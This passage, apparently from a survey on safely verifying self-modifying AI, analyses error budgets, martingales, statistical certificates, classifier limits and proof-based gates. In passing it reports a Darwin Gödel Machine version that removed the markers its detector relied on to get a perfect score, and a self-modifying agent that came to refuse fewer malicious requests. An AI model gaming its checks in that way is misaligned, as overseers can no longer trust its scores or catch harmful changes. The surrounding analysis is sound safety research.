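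The best point on Yudkowsky's side was that the assumptions must be true, and this applies however many changes there are. A test that omits the situations in which an agent does harm has the same flaw whether it checks one change or a billion.

### The martingale proposal

Steinhardt suggested another way to survive many uncertain changes, which is to correlate their failures. The first tool he would try was a martingale, a random process whose next value is on average equal to its present one. He said this would correlate failures by always balancing a step towards failure with the chance of a step away from it.

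Wei Dai, another participant, asked which quantity was supposed to follow such a process. Fallenstein offered an interpretation. Let *X*<sub>*t*</sub> be the quality of the system at time *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Catastrophe occurs if the quality reaches 0, and it then stays at 0 for good. Suppose the system makes only changes that don't lower the expected quality, so that at any later time *u*

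$$\mathbb{E}[X_u \mid I_t]\ge X_t$$

where *I*<sub>*t*</sub> is everything known at time *t*. Since the quality is never more than 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. Therefore

$$P(X_u>0 \mid I_t)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[X_u \mid I_t]\;\ge\;X_t$$

A system with a quality of 0.99 then has at least a 99% chance of never failing, no matter how many changes it makes. (Steinhardt noted that the proper name for a process that rises or stays level on average is a submartingale.)

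For example, suppose the quality starts at 0.9 and each modification raises or lowers it by 0.1 with equal probability. The system fails if the quality reaches 0 and stops modifying itself if it reaches 1. The chance of ever failing is 10%, even though a version at 0.1 has a 50% chance of failing at its next change, because most systems never get that low. An error budget with a 10% total would rule out a 50% risk at any single change, but a martingale allows it if the system rarely faces it.

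Fallenstein's criticism was that this mostly restates the goal, because it requires that the risks not accumulate but gives no way to keep them from accumulating. To make this criticism exact, take any system and let *X*<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability, given what is known at time *t*, that it will never fail. This number lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 after a failure. Its expected future value equals its present value, because nobody can expect new evidence to move a well-founded estimate in a particular direction. So a suitable *X* exists for every system that has any chance of never failing, and the difficulty is to find one that a verifier can measure.

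Steinhardt replied that a restatement can be useful if it suggests a method. He imagined a single quantity that combines the risk to humanity with how much the system still has to learn about the world and about what people want. A system would act only if it didn't expect this quantity to get worse. It could accept a change that adds a little risk now if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks by at least as much.

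Yudkowsky said he didn't know where to start with this, or where the statistical guarantees would come from. He thought they couldn't come from testing, since any shift in the situations the agent faced would invalidate them. One reply was that some statistical tests don't require situations to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution. Such tests exist, but they need other assumptions, and someone still has to show that those hold for the agent in use.

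In the interview with Muehlhauser two months later, Fallenstein described the martingale as a more flexible way to set the risk for each change that sometimes permits slightly larger risks. Most changes would still need extremely high confidence, which experiments couldn't provide. An early change has to keep working as planned even when the AI is far smarter than people and active across the solar system, and nobody can simulate those conditions without already having such resources.

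### How many changes are there?

Paul Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who took part in the workshops behind *Tiling Agents*. In his Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that stable self-improvement needs little special research now because a human-level AI could handle it as part of ordinary decision-making under uncertainty. One of his reasons is that talk of "billions" of changes is misleading and "tens" is closer to the truth.

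His example is a series of ten changes that each make AI development 30% more efficient. Together they make it more than 13 times as efficient (1.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 13.8). By then, the system is so much better at designing AI that it can replace the earlier safety work with something better. With only ten changes, the required confidence in each is modest. Keeping the total risk to 1% allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 per change, while for a billion changes that limit would have to be 100 million times stricter.

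Smaller improvements require more changes to reach the same total: 264 if each improvement is 1%. Christiano replies that developers can collect small changes and adopt them as a package. A developer who waits for a 30% improvement still works at 1/1.3, or at least 77%, of the possible speed, so the loss is below 25%. If the improvements arrive steadily, the average loss is about 12%.

Packaging edits together helps if each decision carries a fixed risk, such as a chance that the verifier malfunctions. It helps less if the risk comes from the edits themselves. A package of 26 edits, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous fault, has a 2.6% chance of containing at least one. The verifier can test one package more thoroughly than 26 separate edits, but packaging reduces this risk only if the tests find the faults. In one run of the Self-Healing Harness experiment, the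 agent accumulated 70 active rules, and its behavior at the end would have been the same whether they were counted as one change or 70.

In the 2013 thread, Jonah Sinick had made a similar objection to the model of many small changes. He compared it to lengthening one's arms by grafting on slivers of tissue, when one could grow new arms in a laboratory and attach them in one operation. Yudkowsky answered that some modifications would be large, but that a system might also gain a lot from many small ones. He also pointed out that people don't make billions of modifications to themselves, so their success at keeping their goals doesn't show that human-quality reasoning is reliable enough to preserve goals through that many.

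Christiano's estimate also stops at the point where better systems take over. If those systems go on modifying themselves, the total risk stays small only if they reduce the chance of error in each change fast enough. They could plausibly do this if their ability to check changes improves along with their other abilities, but they fail if their ability to cause harm grows faster.

### Would a careful agent keep the total risk low?

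Christiano also imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. If the agent considers building a successor, the expected value of doing so is another quantity to estimate. The agent will not predictably overrate or underrate it, so it will make the right trade-off between reliability and speed.

An agent can weigh the risk of each change correctly and still accept a large total risk. Suppose each change multiplies the value of the agent's work by 1.05 but has a 1% chance of destroying everything. Each change then multiplies the expected value by 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, so an agent that maximises expected value accepts it. After 100 such changes, the expected value is about 48 times its starting value, but there is a 63% chance that everything has been destroyed. If we consider that destruction too terrible to gamble on, an agent that shared our values would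 refuse. The argument therefore works only if the agent has the right attitude to the total risk as well as good estimates for each change.

The optimizer's curse also affects the agent's own estimates when it picks the best of many candidates. Humans often forget to correct for it, so an agent that estimates no better than we do might also fail to correct for it.

Rare catastrophes are also a problem because nobody can check an agent's one-in-a-billion forecasts the way people can check whether its 10% forecasts come true about 10% of the time. Current systems can be wrong about much easier questions. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with models that edit their own weights, a small model submitted an edit that reduced its own accuracy to zero.

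The premise that the agent shares our values is the most important, because the verifier exists to preserve it. If it holds for the first version and every change preserves it, the argument works for the whole series. Once a single change breaks it, good estimates no longer help, because the agent will use them to pursue different goals.

### Correlated errors and watchful predecessors

Christiano argues that a change made of many smaller ones isn't necessarily very likely to fail, because failures of related changes are highly correlated. Ordinary software contains thousands of small features, but it fails less often than it would if each feature were an independent risk. If 100 related edits all depend on the same piece of code, they all work when that code is sound.

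He also expects that an unforeseen situation would rarely cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once, which requires their failures to be largely uncorrelated. Suppose three supervisors each miss a dangerous change 1 time in 10. All three miss it 1 time in 1,000 if their misses are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they share the same blind spot. Correlation between supervisors therefore makes a dangerous change more likely to go unnoticed, even though correlation between edits reduces the chance that anything goes wrong.

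Both of Christiano's expectations could hold, because one is about edits and the other is about supervisors. But supervisors built from copies or earlier versions of the same system probably share many of its blind spots. A developer would have to show that the supervisors' blind spots differ, for instance by measuring how often they miss the same planted faults.

Some of those supervisors would be earlier versions of the system, which can watch their successors work and check that new changes do what they should. Christiano thinks this is easiest for small improvements, because the old version is nearly as capable as the new one. He is most concerned about errors that stay hidden because the system still behaves almost as intended while pursuing a slightly different goal. He thinks such errors are much easier to avoid than bugs in general, and that even the calculation by which a system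 decides to deceive could be monitored.

Recent results suggest that old versions of a model can monitor new ones, but may have less evidence to work with in each generation. The monitor that Das and colleagues built missed many of the failures caused by changes to tools, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A chain of supervisors can also miss a slow decline. If each version can be up to 0.5% worse than the last without anyone noticing, the hundredth successor can have lost about 39% of the original quality (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). Comparing each candidate with the first version as well as the latest one limits this decline. Ofria's final test for his simulated organisms uses the same idea.

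Christiano remarks that there is generally no adversary in AI design, so nobody is searching for the rare cases in which a program breaks. But selecting modifications by score can have much the same effect as an adversary. For example, an ordinary search for higher scores produced the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers its detector depended on. Christiano's point therefore holds better for a few deliberate changes than for a search through thousands of automatically generated ones.

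### Can a system test a change and undo it?

A later online debate covered the same problem under the name "zero-shot reasoning", meaning the ability to get new and complicated reasoning right, with well-founded confidence, without any failed attempts to learn from. One side thought a self-improving AI would need this ability. Their example was a plan with 20 parts that each seem 99.9% reliable, so the whole plan should succeed 98% of the time. If overlooked cases make three parts only 80% reliable, the plan succeeds about half the time (0.999<sup>17</sup> × 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.50). Thinking harder about the plan doesn't help if the planner is unable to notice those cases.

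The other side thought ordinary caution would be enough. An AI could test a modified copy of itself on a range of problems and restore the old version if the new one did worse. They expected most bad changes to make a system less competent, not dangerous. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game, was trained for a time with a bug that punished it for reaching level 25, and it still played well. An AI made less competent by a bad change would usually still be able to notice the change and undo it.

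Their opponents replied with the example of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. It sometimes disabled itself, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. The opponents were more worried about changes to the judgement an AI would use to decide whether to revert. An AI might believe that a change affects only its actions when it also affects what the AI will later regard as a mistake, in which case the AI would see no reason to revert. They also feared that each change could seem worth its risk even if a policy of accepting all such changes led to disaster.

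Harmful changes that also disable a system's error detection can account for most of the risk of a lasting error. Suppose 1% of changes are harmful, and the system detects and reverts 99% of those. The chance of a lasting error is then 1 in 10,000 per change, or about 1% over 100 changes, compared with 63% without reverting. If 5% of the harmful changes also disable detection, the chance over 100 changes rises to about 5.8%. Perfect detection of the other harmful changes would only lower it to 4.9%.

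An outside verifier that the system can't modify removes much of this problem, because it tests the new version against the old standard. But it can revert only the changes whose harm its tests detect. SE-Agent solved more software problems after the changes that made it refuse far fewer malicious requests, so a test for lost competence would not have flagged them.

Restoring the old version also doesn't restore what the new one has destroyed. If an agent wipes a company's only copy of its records, going back to the old agent won't recover them. Testing in an isolated copy avoids this for the situations the test includes.

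People who wanted zero-shot reasoning imagined an AI doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thought within hours and revising its plans millions or billions of times. Their opponents considered this extremely unlikely for the first human-level systems. They expected people to stay involved and make corrections along the way, which would leave time to discover that a one-in-a-million risk is too high.

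### Which assumption matters where?

In the next table, each change has a 0.1% chance of a serious error. The table shows how much it matters how many changes are made, whether their errors are independent, and whether changes can be reverted. In the column for a shared cause, all the errors come from a single flaw, so either every change has an error or none does.

| Changes | Independent errors | One shared cause | Independent errors, 99% of them reverted in time |
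|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | Almost certain | 0.1% | Almost certain |

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein about how much confidence each change needs, mostly because they disagree about how many changes there will be. For ten changes, many developers would probably accept the risk in the column for independent errors if the fault only wasted time, but not if it could kill people. The same chance of error per change is far too high for a million changes.

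Whether the martingale proposal works depends on whether errors are independent across modifications. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt both wanted a process in which surviving many changes makes the next one safer, but they disagreed about whether statistics or something closer to logic could provide it. The debate about testing a modified copy is mainly about whether errors can be reversed. Reverting 99% of them would allow about 100 times as many changes for the same total risk, but only if the remaining 1% doesn't include the catastrophes.

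Fallenstein's objection to experiments applies even to the first modification, because testing may fail to reveal a danger if the agent will act in situations that nobody can yet reproduce.

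## What can a statistical certificate promise?

An error budget helps only if the verifier can keep the chance of error in each decision within that decision's share of the budget. Statistical Gödel Machines, the framework that Wu and colleagues propose, do this by requiring a statistical certificate for every change, in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The certificates support a guarantee about the average score over a series of changes, no matter how the system generates them.

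### One round of the protocol

1. The system proposes changes, may try them out on development tasks, and picks one candidate.
2. The verifier freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test procedure.
3. The verifier reserves a share of the error budget for this attempt before it sees any results. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt might get 2.5% and the tenth 0.045%.
4. The verifier draws fresh tasks and runs both versions on each one.
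5. If the paired results meet the threshold for that share, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. If not, the old incumbent stays.

The verifier never restores a share, even if the candidate fails or a crash interrupts the test. Otherwise a system could retry a worthless change until it passed by chance.

One kind of certificate works like a series of bets. The verifier starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed fraction, say half, on the candidate in every paired test. The money grows by half when only the candidate solves the task, shrinks by half when only the incumbent does, and stays the same on a tie. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 2.5% the threshold is 40, which takes ten wins in a row (1.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 58) or a longer run of mixed results.

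The verifier can look at the results after every task and stop as soon as the money reaches the threshold, because the limit on error covers the whole run. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result raises the error rate above the stated one.

### The theorem and its corollary

Let *s*<sub>*k*</sub> be the incumbent and *c*<sub>*k*</sub> the candidate at attempt *k*. Suppose that, whatever happened before, the verifier adopts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent with a probability of at most α<sub>*k*</sub>, and that these shares add up to at most δ. Then

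$$P\big(\text{for some } k,\ c_k \text{ is adopted although } U(c_k)\le U(s_k)\big)\le\delta$$

An error budget doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the system can use everything it learned from earlier attempts to choose the next candidate.

The corollary also requires that *U* stay fixed and that the system change only through this gate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change then raises *U*, so the score of the version in use never falls.

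Neither result guarantees progress, since a gate that rejects every modification satisfies both. Both also require the fresh tasks to come from the situation distribution that defines *U*.

### Experiments with the certified gate

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small problem where they knew the true score of every version. The program estimates the areas under 36 curves with Simpson's rule, which divides each curve into intervals. Each version uses a different number of intervals, from 8 to 64, and its score is the share of the 36 areas it estimates to within a set tolerance. The researchers ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds for each of two tolerances. In every round, the system proposed a random change to the number of intervals and screened it with eight paired tests.

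One policy adopted any change that came out ahead in screening. Two others used up to 1,024 further paired tests and a betting certificate, either at 5% for each change or with one 5% budget for the whole trajectory. These are the results at a tolerance of 0.001:

| Policy | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Average final score | Paired tests per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
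| Certificate, 5% for each change | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Certificate, 5% for the trajectory | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Each trajectory in the 76.5% included at least one change that lowered the score. The certified gate prevented this, but it took about nine times as many tests and raised the final score by less than two points. Observing no errors in 2,000 trajectories is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%. At the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the gate, so the certificates only added more tests.

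The shared budget made no visible difference in this experiment. In a second experiment, with simulated improvements, the shared budget lowered the share of trajectories with an error from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it also blocked more of the useful changes. When a change improved the score by 0.10 and the verifier could run at most 512 tests, the certificate accepted the change only 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt. No valid test with the same error limit and number of results could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time.

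Wu and colleagues also ran the protocol on a neural network that classifies images. The first candidate was 11.7 percentage points better than the incumbent on the development images. On 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the incumbent alone 954 times, so the gate adopted the candidate. The next candidate was 0.43 points better in development, but on fresh draws it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it. Its lead in development was probably luck. This single run with two attempts shows that the procedure works as a piece of engineering, but it can't measure the procedure's error rate.

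### What the certificate leaves out

With one of the simpler certificates, a fixed number of tests *n* is enough if

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2$$

where μ is the true gain in the average score, α is the allowed chance of adopting a candidate that is no better, and β is the allowed chance of missing the real gain. For a gain of 0.10, with α and β both at 5%, this is about 2,400 tests.

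The data-destroying candidate has a gain of 0.10 and destroys data in 1 task out of 10,000. The chance that none of the 2,400 tests would reveal the fault is about 79% (0.9999<sup>2,400</sup> ≈ 0.79). At the tenth attempt, where α is 0.045%, the verifier would need about 4,100 tests, and the chance that none would reveal it is still about 66%. The certificate would be correct, because the average did rise. Wu and colleagues state that their result "does not bound catastrophic tail losses".

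Seeing the fault wouldn't necessarily help either. If the gain were 0.01, the verifier would need about 240,000 tests, and the candidate would destroy data in about 24 of them. If these count as ordinary failures in the score, the candidate will most likely pass.

The certificate can cover the danger if the score accounts for it. On the 0-to-1 scale where destroying data lowers the score by as much as solving 10,000 tasks raises it, the data-destroying candidate has a lower average score than the incumbent, so the gate adopts it with probability at most α.

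Good candidates, however, become much harder to certify. A candidate that solves 10 more tasks in every 100 and never destroys data is now better by only 0.00001 on average, and the formula requires about 240 billion tests to certify it. The betting certificate can require far fewer because it can exploit the fact that most results barely differ. If the verifier bets nearly all its money each time, about 300,000 tests without destroyed data are enough at α = 5%. By the rule of three, the same number is needed to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the rate at which the harm would cancel the gain. Even with better statistics, then, the verifier must still run enough tests to rule out a rare danger.

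### Bio-creep

Requiring a strict improvement every time is sometimes impractical. A hospital may want a cheaper version of a diagnostic program that is about as accurate as the old one. Drug regulators handle this with non-inferiority tests, which check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. If every new treatment is compared only with the last, small losses can add up, a problem called "bio-creep".

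In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical software that updates itself under an automatic approval rule. They judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one of these and lowered the other by at most 0.05.

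In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A program that started at 90% on both would be at 77.5% after 20 updates. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently allowed this decline.

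Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss, but a program that has improved can still fall back to where it started. Feng and colleagues instead required an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. This requirement, together with a limit on statistical errors, controlled bio-creep in the simulation.

The stricter rule can block useful updates. In another simulation, where the proposed versions alternately improved and declined, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because each test could use a larger share of the allowed error. If an error budget has to last forever, less and less of it remains for later updates, which become harder to approve. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time. In their simulations the limit was 0.2 over about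 15 time points, which would allow about two bad approvals in ten such periods. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), this control works only if the data come from the same distribution over the whole period.

A Statistical Gödel Machine requires each change to strictly improve *U*, so its score is very unlikely to decline gradually, but anything *U* leaves out can still get worse little by little. Suppose each of 40 changes raises the share of solved tasks by 0.005 and the rate of destroyed data by 1 in 100,000. After all 40, the share of solved tasks has risen by 20 percentage points and every certificate is correct, but the system destroys data in 1 task out of 2,500. A non-inferiority test on the rate of destroyed data would help only if its margin were tiny. A margin of 0.05, like the one for the medical software,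 would let the rate rise from zero to 5% in a single update.

### Two later frameworks

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes SEA, an agent design from JPMorgan Chase that builds on Statistical Gödel Machines. It addresses the problem that adopting a change can alter the situations the agent meets. The gate calculates a cautious lower limit on the gain and subtracts a correction for this shift:

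$$\text{lower limit on the gain}-\varepsilon\,W\ \ge\ -\text{tolerance}$$

*W* measures how far apart the two versions' results are, and ε is how strongly a change in the agent affects the situations it meets. The correction works only if someone knows an upper limit on ε. If the tolerance is above zero, the gate can also accept slight losses, which makes bio-creep possible again.

Sengupta acknowledges proving nothing about the safety of the combined system. On 52 programming tasks, SEA's additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These runs left out the statistical gate because it took too long, so they provide no evidence that the gate works.

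Safe Harness, now titled *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, splits the change in the average score into two parts. A candidate must gain at least λ on tasks that the incumbent fails, counted as a contribution to the overall average. On tasks that the incumbent handles well, its score may change by at most *d* on average, in either direction. If the incumbent fails a share *Z* of tasks, the overall gain is at least

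$$\lambda-(1-Z)\,d$$

With *Z* = 0.2, λ = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, that is at least 0.06. The rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, which makes it too strict for very good agents. With tasks scored 0 or 1 and *d* = 0.05, an agent that already solves more than about 95% of its tasks can't pass, even with perfect measurement. An alternative rule raises this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses.

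The rule protects tasks that the incumbent handles well, but only on average, so a rare new fault can still get through.

### A claimed limit on safety classifiers

A gate could also judge safety directly, by classifying each modification as safe or unsafe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, claims that such a gate can't stay safe and keep accepting improvements forever. Let *a*<sub>*n*</sub> be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th modification if it is unsafe, and *b*<sub>*n*</sub> the chance that it accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

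$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}a_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}b_n=\infty$$

The condition on *a*<sub>*n*</sub> keeps the total risk limited. The condition on *b*<sub>*n*</sub> means that the system never stops improving.

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe modifications overlap, so that whatever features a safe one has, an unsafe one might have too. It also assumes a limit on how strongly any feature can favour "safe" over "unsafe". Then

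$$b_n\le C\,a_n^{\beta}$$

for a constant *C* and an exponent β between 0 and 1, so a gate that accepts fewer unsafe modifications must also accept fewer safe ones. If *a*<sub>*n*</sub> falls like 1/*n*² and β is 0.8, *b*<sub>*n*</sub> falls at least as fast as 1/*n*<sup>1.6</sup>, and its sum is finite. The system then almost surely stops improving at some point.

The argument covers risks that shrink like 1/*n*<sup>*p*</sup> with *p* above 1. Some risks that shrink more slowly also have a finite sum, and both conditions can hold at once for them. Scrivens therefore adds a limit that applies to any fixed number of modifications.

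Suppose the gate receives one number for each modification. The numbers for safe modifications follow a bell curve with mean 1, and those for unsafe modifications follow one with mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. To accept only one in a million unsafe modifications, the gate must set its threshold at about 4.75. Even if all of a million proposed modifications were safe, it would then accept only about 87. Scrivens compares this with the 500,000 accepted by a verifier that accepts half of all safe modifications and no unsafe ones.

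### Does the limit hold if the evidence grows?

The number 87 depends on the gate taking only one measurement of each modification. Suppose it takes 23 independent measurements and averages them. The two bell curves are then √23 ≈ 4.8 standard deviations apart, and under the same limit on errors the gate accepts about half of the safe modifications. That is about 500,000 out of a million, as many as the ideal verifier accepts.

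The number of measurements can also grow slowly as the system tests more modifications. To keep *a*<sub>*n*</sub> at 1/*n*² and *b*<sub>*n*</sub> at about one half, the gate needs 23 measurements for the thousandth modification and 50 for the millionth. Both of Scrivens's conditions then hold. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes a fixed limit on how far the evidence can separate safe from unsafe modifications, and each added measurement increases that separation. Scrivens's extension to changing conditions also assumes this kind of limit.

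Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for certificates. If the evidence from one attempt can favour a real improvement over a worthless change by at most a factor of *C*, the expected number of changes ever adopted is at most *C*δ. With 512 win-or-loss tests, *C* can be as large as 2<sup>512</sup>, so the result doesn't predict when a real system would stop. They also note that the result doesn't always apply to a gate that gathers more evidence over time.

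A gate can avoid the limit by testing more only if its tests include the situations where unsafe versions do harm. Otherwise, Scrivens's theorem describes the gate fairly well.

### The ball verifier

Scrivens proposes a gate that accepts only small changes around a version already known to be safe. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least a distance *m* from every obstacle on a list of test routes. Suppose also that changing the controller's weights by an amount *s* moves the robot's path by at most *L* × *s*. Any change smaller than

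$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

then moves the path by less than *m*, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on those routes. The acceptable versions form a ball of radius *r* around the safe one, and the gate only has to measure a distance.

The ball verifier escapes the theorem because no unsafe version lies inside the ball, so the assumption that safe and unsafe modifications overlap doesn't hold there. Scrivens presents this as the difference between verification and classification, but the ball verifier is also a yes-or-no rule. The information a gate has therefore matters more than whether we call it a verifier or a classifier.

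A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tests both kinds of gate. All 18 classifiers tested on a simulated robot with 240 weights failed to meet the two conditions. In a separate test with artificial data, a classifier that accepted 86.4% of safe modifications and 18.5% of unsafe ones also counted as a failure. Any gate with a constant error rate above zero fails by definition, because its errors add up without limit, so these results provide little evidence about the theorem. Some of the classifiers were given all 240 weights, which fully determine whether the controller is safe. For these classifiers, safe and unsafe modifications don't overlap, and they may have failed only because 1,000 training examples were too few.

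On the same robot, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was estimated at 44.57, so *r* was about 0.0073. The ball verifier accepted all 500 modifications, and none were unsafe. But these modifications were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers, and a gate that accepted everything would have had the same result. With modifications as large as those given to the classifiers, the ball verifier would accept fewer than 1 in a million.

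To go beyond one ball, the system can move to the best version it has found, run the full safety check there and draw a new ball. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, ten such moves raised the average reward by 4.31 with no false acceptances. When Scrivens added obstacles, one run in five had 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. The guarantee needs a true upper limit on *L*, and here *L* was only estimated. In the run that Scrivens shows in detail, the safety margin also shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the arm almost stopped improving.

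A controller can also count as "safe" in these tests and still sometimes behave dangerously. On Reacher without obstacles, a controller is safe if its mean reward over ten episodes is at least −20. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the mean must be at least 30. A Reacher arm that scores −10 in nine episodes and −100 in the tenth has a mean of −19, so it counts as safe even if it did something dangerous in the tenth. The zero false acceptances on these tasks therefore show only that no accepted controller had a mean below the threshold. The first robot's test is stricter, because touching any obstacle on any listed route makes a controller unsafe, but it covers only those routes.

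Scrivens also applied the gate to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, during 200 steps of further training on a small set of added weights. The safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts. The ball accepted 158 steps without running the prompts, and the model passed the full check on each of the other 42. With a stricter check of 50 prompts, the ball accepted 151 steps, and the model failed 20 of the 49 full checks. It also failed at the end of training. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 151 versions accepted by the ball would have failed, because the gate skips the full check on them to save time.

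Both papers are preprints by the same author, who proposed the theorem and ran the experiments, so anyone who wants to rely on either should look for an independent check first.

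## Would a mathematical proof be enough?

A statistical certificate always leaves some chance of error, and reducing it takes more tests. A proof doesn't rely on samples, so the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, would never adopt a worse version because of a lucky test. How much protection this gives depends on what the machine has to prove.

### What a Gödel machine must prove

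A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for possible rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with a proof about the rewrite. The axioms for these proofs describe the machine's hardware, code and environment, and specify which events count as rewards or penalties. The search program can extend a proof only with an axiom, a logical consequence of earlier lines, or a reading of the machine's own memory, so the proof cannot contain an invalid step.

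The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber's main formula for utility is

$$u = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ, *t* is the present, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and μ is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might react. The formula uses an expected value because the machine rarely knows how the world will respond. It can't prove that a rewrite will bring more reward, only that it will do so on average if the axioms are true.

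The machine doesn't have to calculate either average if it can show which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. It must also account for every later modification the new code would make, which was Schmidhuber's answer when readers asked what prevents those modifications from being destructive. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

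### A proof about an average

Suppose a Gödel machine's utility is the share of tasks it solves, and it considers the data-destroying candidate from the earlier example. If its axioms describe both versions correctly, it may be able to prove that the candidate's utility of 0.90 is greater than its current 0.80. Further testing could not overturn this result. The machine then switches to the candidate, which destroys the user's data in 1 task out of 10,000.

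If destroying data subtracts as much utility as 10,000 solved tasks add, the candidate's average is −0.10 and the target theorem is false. A machine with true axioms can't prove it, so it keeps the incumbent. A proof removes sampling error, but the utility function still determines how much the rare harm counts.

If the utility function is wrong, a proof that a self-modification will score well on it doesn't show that the modification is safe. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector relied on and got a perfect score. A machine rewarded by that detector could have proved in advance that removing the markers would get that score.

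Schmidhuber also allows a utility function based on the worst case, which gives the same score to two versions that both have some chance of destroying data. He describes a relaxed form of the target theorem that requires a rewrite only to be at least as good as the current version. Together, these could let a version that often destroys data replace one that rarely does.

### An untrusted suggester and a safe default

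Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a related design that separates finding a good action from checking it. The "suggester" can be a very capable program that nobody fully trusts. After each observation *o*, it may propose an action *a* together with a proof that

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\text{default})$$

where *EU* is expected utility. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default action, which could be to do nothing. An action can include changing the agent's own code, so the same rule covers self-modification.

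If everything the proof system proves is true, the agent will do at least as well as the default on average, even if the suggester is mistaken or hostile. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so the part that must be trusted can be small.

A register example from *Tiling Agents*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, has convenient payoffs for seeing what the default does. The possible gain is 20, the default is worth 0, and the penalty is −1,000. Suppose the suggester proposes an action that brings the penalty with probability *p* and the gain otherwise. Its expected utility is

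$$20(1-p) - 1{,}000p = 20 - 1{,}020p$$

If the suggester can't prove anything about *p*, the agent takes the default. It gives up a possible gain of 20 but doesn't risk losing 1,000. If the suggester can prove that *p* is 1%, the expected utility of acting is 9.8, so the agent acts. If it keeps taking such actions, the risk adds up just as it does over many modifications.

The verifier accepts any action for which *p* is provably below about 1.96%. A hostile suggester could therefore keep choosing actions with a 1.9% chance of the penalty, even if better ones were available. The default protects against actions that nobody can justify, but not against gambles that are worthwhile on average. The default also has to be safe, and doing nothing isn't safe for a program that is landing an aircraft.

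### Proofs that cover every action

A proof can also cover every action instead of an average. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the example of an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. Before it installs an update, the system requires a proof that the update will obey this rule and that any later updates it permits will too.

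A single exception makes such a statement false, so if the data-destroying candidate deletes a file in even one situation out of a billion, there is no valid proof that it never does. A valid proof therefore rules out rare failures within the model it uses, which neither a high average nor any number of ordinary tests can do.

A proof can only establish a statement that is exactly true. An agent whose language model picks its words partly at random may have a tiny chance of writing almost any command, so "this model never writes a harmful command" is probably false for every version. It may still be possible to prove that the operating system never carries out a command that overwrites the file, because the system can block that command whatever the model writes.

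### When the successor has to prove things too

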